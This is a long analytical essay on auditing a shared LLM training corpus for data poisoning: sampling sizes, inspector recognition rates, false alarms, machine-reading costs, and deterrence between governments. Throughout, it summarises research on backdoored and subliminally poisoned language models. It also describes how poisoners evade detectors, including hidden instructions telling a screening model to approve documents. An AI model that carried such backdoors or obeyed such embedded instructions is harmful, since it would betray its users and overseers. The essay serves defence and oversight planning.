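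A capable state can guess the weights. Its experts read the same research as the auditor's experts and can test drafts against every detector they can obtain. They need only 250 documents to receive low risk scores, and they can take as long as they like. An auditor should probably assume that they will succeed.

Even a poisoner who knows the weights exactly can't tell which 18 million documents will be in the uniform sample, because the random numbers that select them don't exist until the contributors have fixed their data. Guessing the weights can therefore reduce the detection probability to 36% at most.

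An auditor with several scores does better to divide the targeted inspections among them than to pick one score at random and keep the choice secret. Suppose there are ten scores, each marking a different 1% of the corpus, and the poisoner can evade nine of them but leaves half the poison in the 1% that the tenth marks. If the auditor uses all 2 million targeted inspections on one score chosen at random, the overall detection probability is about 42%. Dividing them equally among the ten raises it to about 50%. As with the coin toss between two halves of the corpus, concentrating the inspections brings diminishing returns. If the poisoner can evade all ten scores, the probability is 36% under either plan.

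An insider might tell a contributor which documents the auditor has drawn. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows how much even a small leak can hurt the defender. In its example, a defender with two guards and four sites guards each of the first two sites two-thirds of the time and each of the other two one-third of the time. With no leak, the defender's average score is 0. If the defender always guards either the first two sites or the last two, an attacker who sees whether the first site has a guard knows where both guards are, and the average falls to −4/3. If the defender varies which sites are guarded together, while guarding each site just as often, the average falls only to −8/9.

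Sampling plans with the same inclusion probabilities can differ in how much a leak reveals. If an auditor samples whole files, someone who learns that one document is in the sample knows that the rest of its file is too, whereas if the auditor draws each document independently, the leak reveals nothing about the others. A leak is useful to a contributor only if they can still change or withhold documents, so it doesn't help them once the auditor has a complete copy.

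If the sampling weights are secret, a government may suspect the auditor of singling out its data. The auditor could publish a hash of the weights before the random numbers appear, then reveal the weights to the consortium's members after the audit so they can check that nobody changed them. Revealing the weights would teach every contributor how to evade the next audit, though, so the consortium might show them only to a few trusted reviewers. The auditor can make the uniform part of the sample fully public, and should base any guaranteed detection probability on that part alone.

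### Sampling in proportion to length

Financial auditors often choose random dollars instead of random invoices, then examine the invoice each dollar belongs to. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to be chosen as one for $100. An auditor of training data can do the same by choosing random tokens and reading the document each one comes from, so a document's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its length.

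In the 250-document experiment, the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000, or one in 619,000, were in poisoned documents. By the rule of three, drawing about 1.85 million tokens at random gives a 95% chance of landing in at least one poisoned document. If documents in the training data averaged 1,000 tokens, a uniform sample of documents would need about 3.1 million draws for the same chance. Drawing by token needs fewer because it favors longer documents, and the poisoned ones averaged 1,680 tokens.

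In the reference case, the same poison would make up 420,000 of 10 trillion tokens, and a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document would require about 71 million draws, compared with 119 million in a uniform sample. A poisoner can reverse this advantage by writing shorter documents. If the 250 documents averaged 200 tokens, as those in the agent experiments did, the same chance would require about 600 million draws. The next table compares three ways of using 119 million inspections in the reference case.

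| Method | 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens | 250 poisoned documents of 200 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform by document | 95% | 95% |
| In proportion to length | 99% | 45% |
| Half of each | 98% | 83% |

The safer method depends partly on whether an attack needs a certain number of documents or a certain amount of text, which experiments haven't yet settled. An auditor who isn't sure could use a mix of the methods.

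Drawing by length is most useful against poison in one very long document. If all 420,000 tokens were in a single file, a uniform sample of 119 million documents would have a 1.2% chance of including it, while the 71 million draws by length would still have a 95% chance.

Long documents also take longer to read. With Dolma 3's mix of sources, the average document selected this way would have at least 1,750 tokens, nearly twice the average in a uniform sample, largely because a tenth of the selected documents would be academic papers. Reading 71 million documents selected this way in full would take more time than reading the 119 million in the uniform sample.

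The auditor can avoid this by splitting every document, not only the very long ones, into passages of about 1,000 tokens and sampling those uniformly. About 71 million passages would then give the same 95% chance of including some of the 420,000 poisoned tokens, with 40% less reading than the uniform sample of documents. However, an inspector who sees only one passage may find only the trigger or only the behaviour it sets off, and neither may look suspicious alone.

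## What if the inspector does not recognise a poisoned document?

If inspectors recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the auditor in the reference case needs about 238 million inspections for a 95% detection probability, instead of 119 million. An auditor with enough money can pay for the extra inspections, but a larger sample doesn't help if no inspector recognises that kind of poison.

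The recognition rate, s, is the chance that an inspector, human or machine, identifies a poisoned document it has examined. To catch a particular poisoned document, the auditor has to draw it, with probability n/N, and the inspector has to recognise it, with probability s. Both happen with probability s·n/N, so the detection probability is

1 − (1 − s·n/N)^d

Since s and n appear only as a product, halving the recognition rate doubles the sample the auditor needs.

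| Recognition rate | Detection probability with 119 million inspections | Inspections for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 119 million |
| 90% | 93% | 132 million |
| 50% | 78% | 238 million |
| 10% | 26% | 1.19 billion |
| 1.2% | 3.5% | 10 billion (a census) |

In the last row, the inspector examines the entire corpus and overlooks about 247 of the 250 poisoned documents, yet still has a 95% chance of recognising at least one. Only a program can read all 10 billion documents. By this arithmetic, a very poor detector that reads everything is as likely to find at least one poisoned document as a perfect reader with a sample of 119 million.

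A clean result is also weaker evidence when the inspector misses some poisoned documents. After a clean sample of 100 million documents, the upper bound is 298 poisoned documents if the inspector recognises all of them, but about 600 if the inspector recognises half.

### Why one miss usually means many

The formula assumes that misses are independent, meaning that overlooking one poisoned document doesn't make the inspector more likely to overlook the next. This is usually wrong. All 250 documents have to teach the model the same behaviour, so one team will probably write them to the same design. An inspector who mistakes one of the login tutorials for a genuine one will probably miss the other 249 too.

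In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of filter on several poisoned fine-tuning datasets. One looked for words that were unusually common compared with ordinary data, and the other used a language model to judge the examples. On each dataset, each filter caught either all of the poisoned examples or fewer than 6% of them. On one dataset, the word filter caught none of them and the language model caught them all.

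Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inspectors can recognise the poisoner's design, and therefore every poisoned document, and a 50% chance that they can't recognise any. The average recognition rate is 50%, but the audit is much weaker than the formula suggests.

| Inspections | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if inspectors recognise all or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 119 million | 78% | 47.5% |
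| 238 million | 95% | 49.9% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 10 billion (a census) | over 99.99% | 50% |

Reality may lie between the two columns, with inspectors recognising most documents of some designs and a few of others. Any variation of this kind lowers the detection probability, so an auditor who puts an average recognition rate into the formula will overstate it.

A machine census can still catch poisoned documents if its recognition rate for the poisoner's design is low, but not if the rate is zero. At 1%, a census has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 documents, and at 0.1% the chance is 22%. As with risk scores, a poisoner who can test drafts on a copy of the program can turn a low rate into zero.

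Adding a different kind of inspector can help more than adding inspections. If two programs each have a 50% chance of recognising a poisoned document's design, and they look for unrelated things, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Two programs built on the same language model may well miss the same designs, in which case the chance stays close to 50%.

### Which kinds of poison are easiest to see?

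A reader would immediately notice the gibberish in the documents from the 250-document experiment, but might not recognise it as an attack. Odd trigger words are also easy to detect. On a standard test dataset whose poisoned examples contained a made-up word, both of Draganov and colleagues' filters caught every poisoned example. The word filter flagged none of the clean examples, while the judge flagged 6% of them.

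Poisoned documents are harder to recognise when they are written as ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs in two styles. One imitated transcripts of conversations with an agent, a format that a filter could look for. The other was ordinary technical writing with no fixed format. The technical writing was far more effective than the transcripts and produced the high success rates reported earlier.

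Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison. That requirement applies to cleaning a corpus, since a filter that removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250. An auditor needs to recognise only one poisoned document, though even that may be hard. An inspector can't treat every instruction to download and run a program as poison, because honest installation guides contain the same instruction.

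**Triggers that never appear in the corpus.** In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) looked for a way for dataset owners to prove that someone had trained a model on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, then computed texts that would change a model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret itself. They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The models learned the secret even though it appeared nowhere in the corpus and the computed texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

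A search of that corpus for the trigger would find nothing, even if it covered every document. But the computed texts are jumbles of words, and when Bouaziz and colleagues ran a quality classifier over them, it rated every one as low quality. A developer who filtered for quality would probably remove them before training. The researchers made no particular effort to disguise the texts and think further work could make them less obvious.

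A poisoned document may have nothing visibly wrong with it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from unrelated text that another model wrote. For example, researchers can tell a model to love owls, have it write lists of numbers, and train a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy may then also prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* warns that standard auditing of the data would not catch the signal that carries the trait.

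Subliminal learning normally requires both models to start from the same weights. An outsider who posts web pages before a consortium has trained anything can't meet that condition, but a member who contributes post-training data could, because the members may all have the base model by then.

Draganov and colleagues showed that training data can pass a preference from one model to a different model. They told a model to feel positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday requests briefly. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, or in which a language model detected any favourable feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the answers that Google's Gemma 3 gave while favouring Reagan. Even with a random tenth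 of the data discarded, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites.

The researchers then gave the filters unrealistic advantages. A judge that was told the target, the method and which model had written the data still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Rewriting every answer with another model lowered the 80% only to 60%. They even trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, but it stopped only one of four attacks.

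The 5.8% recognition rate overstates how well the filters detected poison, because they flagged clean data about as often. Without any inside knowledge, the word filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset and the judge flagged 7.8%. The flags therefore did not help an auditor distinguish poison from harmless text, and the effective recognition rate was close to zero. Putting 5.8% into the formula would wrongly make a machine census seem almost certain to succeed. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human readers, though the poisoned examples looked harmless to the researchers.

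This attack poses little threat to the pretraining corpus in the reference case, because its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. That share was 100% in most of the experiments, though a version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. The attack is more worrying for a post-training dataset from one contributor. About half of any random sample from the version with a trigger would be poisoned, and an inspector would probably pass all of it.

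Removing the examples that openly display a trait may not be enough either. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers several explanations for traits that survive such filtering, including that very mild examples slip through and teach the model a stronger version of the trait.

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe a method called GradDiff in *GhostBusters*, a post of 26 November 2026. It identified the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. They note that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but perform poorly when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. Their test data came with a clean version of the same dataset, which an auditor would not normally have.

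### Data that is harmless on its own

An auditor could train a small model on a contributor's documents, instead of reading them, and see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how this test could miss poisoned documents.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained any German. A copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it didn't.

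Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects, and the model tends to link German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the hidden German signal, so the model links German to the name instead, which creates a backdoor.

The effect isn't limited to hidden signals. A model trained on 600 requests from Michael, which researchers had answered with obsolete bird names, adopted a 19th-century manner in 8.1% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 71.9%.

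In a consortium, one member's dataset could therefore pass a training test alone but create a backdoor when developers combine it with another member's clean data. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and absent when all of them were. The auditor should therefore test each contribution mixed with clean data of the same kind, in several proportions. Even then, the tester would have to mention Michael to detect the German backdoor.

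Questioning the trained model has the same weakness. When Draganov and colleagues directly asked poisoned models about their preferences, a judge noticed something wrong in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. The questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

All of these experiments involved fine-tuning existing models, usually with a much higher share of poisoned data than a pretraining attacker could manage. Clarke and colleagues also found that the backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data they added. It is unclear whether 250 poisoned documents in 10 billion could work this way.

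### Documents that look suspicious only in numbers

An insecure login routine looks like a mistake in a single tutorial, but like an attack when ten tutorials from unrelated websites share the same flaw and the same project name. If inspectors need to see several poisoned documents before they suspect an attack, the auditor needs a larger sample.

| Poisoned documents the sample must contain | Sampling fraction for a 95% chance | Documents |
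| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% | 119 million |
| 2 | 1.9% | 190 million |
| 5 | 3.6% | 360 million |
| 10 | 6.2% | 620 million |

These figures understate the difficulty, because someone also has to notice that the poisoned documents are connected. Reading 190 million documents at one minute each would take 1,600 people about a year. If a sample contained two poisoned documents, they would almost certainly go to different readers, and each reader would see only a single tutorial that looked careless.

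Computers are better suited to finding this kind of repetition. A program can count how many documents in the whole corpus contain each unusual string, such as a name, a web address or a line of code, without having to recognise anything as poison. The project name would appear in all 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, whereas a 1.2% sample would typically contain only two or three of them. A reviewer can then compare the documents that share a string, which makes a common design much easier to see.

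A full count works better than sampling when the poison repeats an exact string that is rare elsewhere. The ordinary trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments would partly defeat such a count. The backdoor fired about as often on file paths that were never in the poisoned documents (92.0%) as on paths that were (92.2%), so a poisoner doesn't have to repeat any complete path. The company's name recurs, but it also appears in many harmless documents. However, the malicious command always used the same web address, which a count of rare addresses could have exposed.

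Counting strings won't find a trigger that is absent from the corpus, as in *Winter Soldier*, or a trait hidden in lists of numbers. It also turns up harmless repetitions, such as licences and quotations, but the auditor can drop many of these by keeping only strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents.

### A million false alarms

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless documents that an inspector flags. Even a rate of 0.01% produces about a million false flags over 10 billion documents. Only 250 of those documents are poisoned, so at most about one flag in 4,000 is correct.

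The auditor therefore can't assume that a flagged document is poisoned, but can use a two-stage audit: a program examines the whole corpus, and people read what it flags. Reading a million flagged documents at a minute each would take about eight working years, compared with nearly 1,000 for the uniform sample. If the program caught a reasonable share of the poison, the readers wouldn't need to read every flagged document. The next table assumes that the readers recognise any poisoned document they read.

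| Poisoned documents among the million flags | Flags to read for a 95% chance | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 11,900 | 200 hours |
| 125 | 23,700 | 395 hours |
| 25 | 113,000 | 1,880 hours |
| 3 | 632,000 | 10,500 hours |
| 0 | impossible | |

The reading needed is roughly

119 million × (false alarm rate ÷ recognition rate)

where both rates are the program's. A program that flags 0.01% of harmless documents and half the poisoned ones cuts the reading by a factor of 5,000. If it flags 7.8% of harmless documents, as one of Draganov and colleagues' judges did, the readers would have to get through 9.3 million documents even if it caught all the poison. If it flags poison no more often than harmless text, the two rates cancel and the readers are back to 119 million.

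An auditor can therefore set the program to flag fewer documents than a developer would when cleaning the corpus. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the recognition rate from 90% to 30% but cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.01%. The developer would leave 175 of the 250 poisoned documents in the corpus instead of 25, but the auditor's readers would need to read about 40,000 documents instead of 1.3 million. The auditor shouldn't make the setting so strict that the program might miss every poisoned document.

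The false alarm rate is easy to measure. Nearly every document in the corpus is harmless, so the share that the program flags is almost exactly its false alarm rate. The recognition rate needs a separate test.

Human readers raise false alarms too. If they wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless documents poisoned, reviewing a million flagged documents would lead to about 1,000 false accusations, which could be very damaging in a consortium of governments. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should search the whole corpus for documents with the same names, addresses or code. If the document is one of the poisoned tutorials, the search should find some of the other 249, but if it contains an honest programmer's mistake, the search may well find nothing similar. Finding no matches doesn't prove a document harmless, since the poisoner may have varied the wording.

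### Sampling what the program didn't flag

A program that finds no poisoned documents may have missed them all, so it seems natural to check a random sample of the documents it passed. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and use it when they search a company's files for evidence that it must give the other side in a lawsuit. *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* (Levine, 2015) describes sampling the documents that a keyword search left out to estimate how many relevant ones it missed, then using the results to choose better keywords.

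This works in lawsuits because relevant documents are often fairly common. Levine gives 2,401 documents as the sample size needed to estimate a proportion within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If a keyword search missed 5% of the relevant documents, and the missed documents made up 1% of the unselected pile, a sample of that size from the pile would contain about 24 of them.

Suppose instead that a program has flagged half of the 250 poisoned documents. The other 125 are scattered among nearly 10 billion unflagged documents, or about one in every 80 million. A random sample of 2,401 unflagged documents would have a 0.003% chance of including a poisoned one. If the sample contained none, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the program had missed fewer than about 12.5 million poisoned documents.

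Readers would have to inspect 237 million documents, twice as many as in the original uniform sample, to have a 95% chance of drawing one of the 125 poisoned documents. They would also have to recognise documents that the program had missed. An elusion test of a few thousand documents can still be useful against large attacks. For example, it would probably include a poisoned document if the program had missed an attack on 0.1% of the corpus.

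### Measuring the recognition rate with planted documents

An auditor can measure the recognition rate much as a consortium would test a risk score. A separate team writes poisoned documents to a particular design, and the auditor mixes them with ordinary ones and counts how many of the poisoned documents the inspectors find.

If inspectors find 299 out of 299, the auditor can be 95% confident that their recognition rate for that design is at least 99%. Inspectors with a true rate of 99% would find all 299 with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%, and a lower rate would make that result even less likely.

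| Recognition rate to support with 95% confidence | Planted documents, all found |
| --- | --- |
| At least 50% | 5 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

Most audits don't need to test inspectors on 299 documents of a single design. Raising the recognition rate from 90% to 99% reduces the required sample only from 132 million documents to 120 million, so testing ten designs with 29 documents each is more useful. Inspectors might find all 29 documents of nine designs and none of the tenth, and an average recognition rate of 90% would not show that they had missed an entire design.

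A machine census needs even less evidence, because it requires a recognition rate of only 1.2%. If the program catches just one of four planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recognition rate for that design is at least 1.2%. The program would have to miss 250 planted documents in a row before the auditor could be equally confident that the rate was below 1.2%.

These figures hold only for the design that the team tested. Finding 299 gibberish documents does not measure how often inspectors would recognise a misleading tutorial. Recognition rates may differ even between two sets of tutorials if one team writes more skilfully. Planted documents provide no estimate for a design that nobody on the auditor's side has thought of. The auditor should therefore name the tested designs next to any detection probability.

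Tests can also overstate how well human inspectors detect poison. If one document in 100 is planted, readers learn to expect poison and stay alert. In the real corpus, one document in 40 million would be poisoned, and most readers would never see one. The auditor can make the test more realistic by spreading the planted documents thinly over several months, without telling readers how many to expect. Measuring each reader separately would be a lot of work. Reading 132 million documents in a year would take 1,100 people, and giving each of them 29 test documents would require about 32,000 in total.

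The auditor should add test documents only to the inspectors' reading queue, not to the corpus, where a forgotten one could end up in training. The auditor should also publish a hash of each test document before the audit begins. Otherwise, a contributor caught with a poisoned document could claim it was one of the tests.

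## What assurance can a consortium member afford?

A consortium member could have a small language model read all 10 billion documents in the reference case for about $1.25 million. Having people read a uniform sample of 119 million documents would cost about $119 million. If a cheap program can recognise the poison at all, the member has little reason to run it on only a sample. Sampling still matters for examination by people or the strongest models, which is slower and too expensive to apply to the whole corpus.

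### The price of one reading

The earlier estimates allowed one minute per document, which is quick for a text of about 750 words. At two minutes each, 119 million documents take about 4 million hours, or 2,200 person-years if a reader works 1,800 hours a year. If an hour costs $30 including supervision, each document costs $1. The sample would then cost $119 million, roughly a tenth of the European Future AI Initiative's starting funds, and having people read every document would cost $10 billion. Readers who can judge computer code or a less common language would probably cost more.

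Small language models are thousands of times cheaper. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $0.10 for every million tokens that GPT-6 Luna read and $0.50 for every million it wrote, so one pass over the corpus's 10 trillion tokens would cost $1 million. With 200 tokens of instructions and a ten-token verdict for each document, the total would be $1.25 million. OpenAI's November price list, *Flagship models*, gives prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger model. If Astra writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each document, a reading costs about three cents.

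| Reader | Cost per document | Sample of 119 million | Census of 10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna, short verdict | $0.000125 | $15,000 | $1.25 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with reasoning | $0.03 | $3.5 million | $300 million |
| A person, two minutes | $1 | $119 million | $10 billion |

Machine reading is also getting cheaper. In August, OpenAI charged twice as much for Luna's predecessor. Customers who can wait up to eight hours for an answer now get 40% off, which would cut the Luna census to $750,000. Mistral AI, a French developer, offers small models that customers can train to classify text, at $0.04 to $0.10 per million tokens. Governments that don't want to send their data to any company could run an openly available model on their own computers.

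Developers already run programs over corpora of this size. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens. To pick out its educational pages, the researchers had a large model grade about 500,000 pages and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades. Running the classifier over the whole dataset took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Hugging Face, the company behind the project. At that speed the reference corpus would take 4,000 GPU-hours, or 0.004% of the 100 million GPU-hours a year that the European initiative's members plan to add.

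But educational pages are common, and the classifier had hundreds of thousands of graded examples to learn from. It kept 8% of the dataset. An auditor has no such collection for an unknown poisoner's work, and can't afford a program that flags close to 8% of the corpus. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 100 million flags, which would cost $100 million to have people read.

The census is good value only if the program flags poison much more often than harmless text. With the program from the previous section, which flags half the poisoned documents and 0.01% of the harmless ones, people would need to read about 24,000 flagged documents for a 95% chance of finding poison. That would add $24,000 to the bill, and the whole audit would cost less than $1.3 million. The auditor should test the program on documents that contain hidden instructions to approve them, since a poisoner could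 easily add such instructions.

Some checks are too slow for any large sample. An expert who spent an hour on each document, running its code and tracing the page's history, might cost $100 per document. A million dollars would then pay for 10,000 documents, and a uniform sample of that size has a 0.025% chance of including any poison. These checks make more sense for documents that a program or an ordinary reader has already flagged.

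### What a clean result is worth

By the earlier calculation, members who initially thought there was a 10% chance that someone had planted 250 poisoned documents should lower that estimate to about 0.6% if an audit of 119 million documents finds none. If an audit of one million finds none, they should lower it only to 9.8%, after spending $1 million on readers.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the poisoner used a design the readers can't recognise, in which case they miss all 250 documents. Imagine 1,000 consortia like this one, of which 100 have poisoned data. In 50 of the 100 poisoned corpora, the audit finds nothing, however large the sample. With a sample of 119 million documents, it also misses the poison in 2.5 of the other 50, on average. The 900 clean corpora pass too, so the chance of poison after a clean result is 52.5/952.5, or 5.5%.

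The table gives the same calculation for four budgets. The detection probabilities and upper bounds assume that readers recognise every poisoned document they see.

| Documents read | Cost with people | Cost with GPT-6.2 Astra | Detection probability | Upper bound after a clean result (95% confidence) | A 10% belief falls to | The same, if readers may not know the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
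| 1 million | $1 million | $30,000 | 2.5% | 30,000 | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 10 million | $10 million | $300,000 | 22% | 3,000 | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 million | $50 million | $1.5 million | 71% | 600 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 119 million | $119 million | $3.5 million | 95% | 250 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

In the last column, no budget can bring the belief below 50/950, or 5.3%. A machine census reaches that limit for $1.25 million plus the cost of checking its flags, if the small model also has an even chance of recognising the design. Under these assumptions, using the cheapest reader on every document gives slightly more assurance than paying people about a hundred times as much to read 119 million documents.

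The next million dollars should therefore go to a second program that looks for signs unrelated to those the first one uses. If the second program also has a 50% chance of recognising the design, two clean results bring the belief down to 2.7%. A program that misses the same designs as the first would leave it at 5.3%. A consortium may struggle to tell in advance which kind it is buying. The 50% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual chance for poison written by a government.

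Members can also draw different conclusions from the same clean result. Suppose two governments each think there is an even chance that the readers don't know the design. After a clean audit of 119 million documents, the government that initially put the chance of poison at 50% should still put it at 34%, while the one that began at 10% should put it at 5.5%. Neither is mistaken, because each multiplied its starting odds by the same miss probability, 52.5%. The auditor should therefore publish the miss probability, with the assumptions behind it, and let each government apply it to its own starting belief.

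Some audit standards require smaller samples when prior trust is higher. ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022), for example, has separate sampling plans for low, middle and high trust. That would cause trouble in a consortium, because the members who trust the others least would want the largest samples and would have to persuade the others to pay for them. The plans also start with a small sample and draw a second only if the first gives an unclear result. If one document in 40 million were poisoned, a small first sample would almost always be clean, so it would reveal little about whether someone had poisoned the corpus.

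A consortium could choose a confidence level other than 95%. Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests vary the level with the harm a pest could do. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) gives 99% as the usual level for plants meant for planting, and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. With human readers, an 80% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents would cost $64 million, and a 99% chance would cost $183 million.

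### Sharing the work

Five members can divide the audit without coordinating their samples. If each draws its own uniform sample of about 24 million documents, each has a 45% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. But the probability that all five samples miss them is 0.55^5, or 5%, the same as for one sample of 119 million. Without coordination, the five samples overlap by about 600,000 documents in total. With human readers, each member would pay about $24 million.

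The pooled audit works only if each member believes the other four, since a member that planted the poison would be unlikely to report finding it. Each government can calculate how much assurance the audit gives it by leaving out any clean reports it doesn't trust.

| Members whose reports one trusts, including one's own | Detection probability |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 2 | 70% |
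| 1 | 45% |

Losing one honest reporter only slightly reduces a member's chance of learning about the poison. A member that suspects A still has a 91% chance of hearing about it from the other three or from its own readers.

With 119 million readings, the audit is more likely to find poison if it reads each document once, even with two of the five members lying, than if two members read every document and everyone is honest. Double reading is the obvious protection against dishonest reports, but it would reduce coverage to about 60 million documents and the detection probability to 78%, even with no dishonest members. A second reading guards only against a false report on that one document, whereas reading a new document also adds another chance of finding poison.

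Planted test documents don't solve the problem either, because they only show whether A's readers are competent. If A is the poisoner, its officials could report every test document and pass only their own poison, which they would recognise. A's perfect test score would then make its false report more convincing.

False accusations are easier to deal with than false clean reports. If A claims to have found poison in B's data, the other members can open the document and judge for themselves, provided a complete copy is in a shared store. But they can't check a clean report on 24 million documents without rereading the documents. A joint inspectorate with staff from all five governments might earn more trust than five national teams. The IAEA, which has this role for nuclear material, describes itself as an "objective international auditor" whose assurance helps to dispel distrust between states.

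Each member benefits from the others' reading, so each is tempted to free-ride. Suppose every member thinks there is a 10% chance of 250 poisoned documents, and would lose $2 billion if they went undetected. A member deciding alone should pay $1 to read another document only if that reduces its expected loss by more than $1. With these figures, no member has a selfish reason to read more once the miss probability falls to 20%, after about 64 million documents.

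Together, though, the five would lose $10 billion, so they should keep reading until the miss probability falls to 4%, which takes about 128 million documents. If each decides separately, they read half as many documents and run five times the risk of a miss. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on the size of the audit and each member's share of the bill.

Free-riding is a much smaller problem with machine reading. A census would cost $1.25 million, so even E could pay for its own and wouldn't have to trust anyone else's. Five separate censuses would cost about $6 million in all. They might be the best use of the money if the members deliberately chose different programs.

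### Deterrence and blame

An audit that will probably fail can still deter a poisoner if getting caught is costly enough. By the rule given earlier for inspected states, a contributor that weighs only gains and losses will comply if

penalty > gain × β / (1 − β)

An audit of one million documents has a 2.5% detection probability, so the probability of a miss, β, is 0.975 and the penalty must exceed 39 times the gain. A member expelled from the consortium loses at most the value of its membership. For expulsion to deter, a hidden backdoor in software used by four other governments would have to be worth less than a thirty-ninth of that value, which is hard to believe. The audit therefore deters very little, while one with a 95% detection probability deters even if the penalty is only about a twentieth of the gain.

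These figures assume that whoever planted the poison gets the blame. If the other members correctly blame the poisoner only one time in ten, and otherwise just remove the poison, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed if blame is certain | Penalty needed if blame is correct one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 39 times the gain | 390 times |
| 22% | 3.5 times | 35 times |
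| 50% | equal to the gain | 10 times |
| 95% | 0.05 times | 0.5 times |

The published hashes would prove which member submitted a document, but not who wrote it. For a web page, investigators could look for another copy in an independent archive such as Common Crawl. If the archived page is clean and the contributor's copy has the backdoor, someone changed it after collection, and suspicion falls on the contributor or an intruder in its computers. If both copies contain the poison, it was probably on the public web before collection. That doesn't clear the contributor, because its own agents could have posted it. A hostile member might even plant poison on websites that a rival is likely to collect, to embarrass the rival in an audit.

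The consortium could avoid the argument by holding every contributor responsible for any poison in its data, whoever planted it, which would give members a strong reason to screen what they submit. But harsh penalties would punish honest states for other people's attacks, and a member that found poison in its own data might quietly delete it instead of warning the others, who may have collected pages from the same attacker. A milder rule seems more workable, in which the contributor pays for a thorough search of the source that the poison came from and the consortium leaves that source out until the search is finished.

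None of this deters an outsider whom nobody can identify, but a stronger audit still reduces what the outsider can expect to gain. If 95% of attempts fail, the expected gain is only a twentieth of the value of a working backdoor, and that may not cover the cost of placing 250 documents. Posting automated comments is so cheap, however, that the lower return probably wouldn't stop a determined government.

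### How nuclear inspectors afford it

The IAEA uses the formula for uniform sampling to decide how many containers of nuclear material to check. In place of the poison count, its safeguards glossary uses the smallest number of containers a state would have to tamper with to divert a chosen amount of material. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula overestimates the required sample size by at most three items in every case relevant to safeguards.

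The chosen amount is usually one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to build a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. An auditor of training data has no such agreed figure. Physics and engineering set a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but the figure of 250 documents comes from experiments on one simple backdoor, and a cleverer poisoner might need fewer.

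Nuclear inspectors often accept detection probabilities well below 95%. The glossary lists three common levels: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). Bevill and colleagues use the example of an invented enrichment plant with 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 60 kilograms of uranium-235. A state would have to tamper with at least two cylinders to get 75 kilograms. The next table applies the formula to those cylinders and to the reference case.

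| Detection probability | Cylinders to check out of 500, two tampered with | Documents to read out of 10 billion, 250 poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 53 | 8.9 million |
| 50% | 147 | 27.7 million |
| 90% | 342 | 91.7 million |

For a 90% chance of detection, the nuclear inspectors must check 68% of the cylinders, while the data auditor must read less than 1% of the corpus. The inspectors still have the easier job, but only because there are so few cylinders. At an hour per check, two people could finish all 342 in about a month. Uranium is heavy and comes in large containers, so one cylinder in 250 must be short for a diversion to matter, whereas one poisoned document in 40 million is enough.

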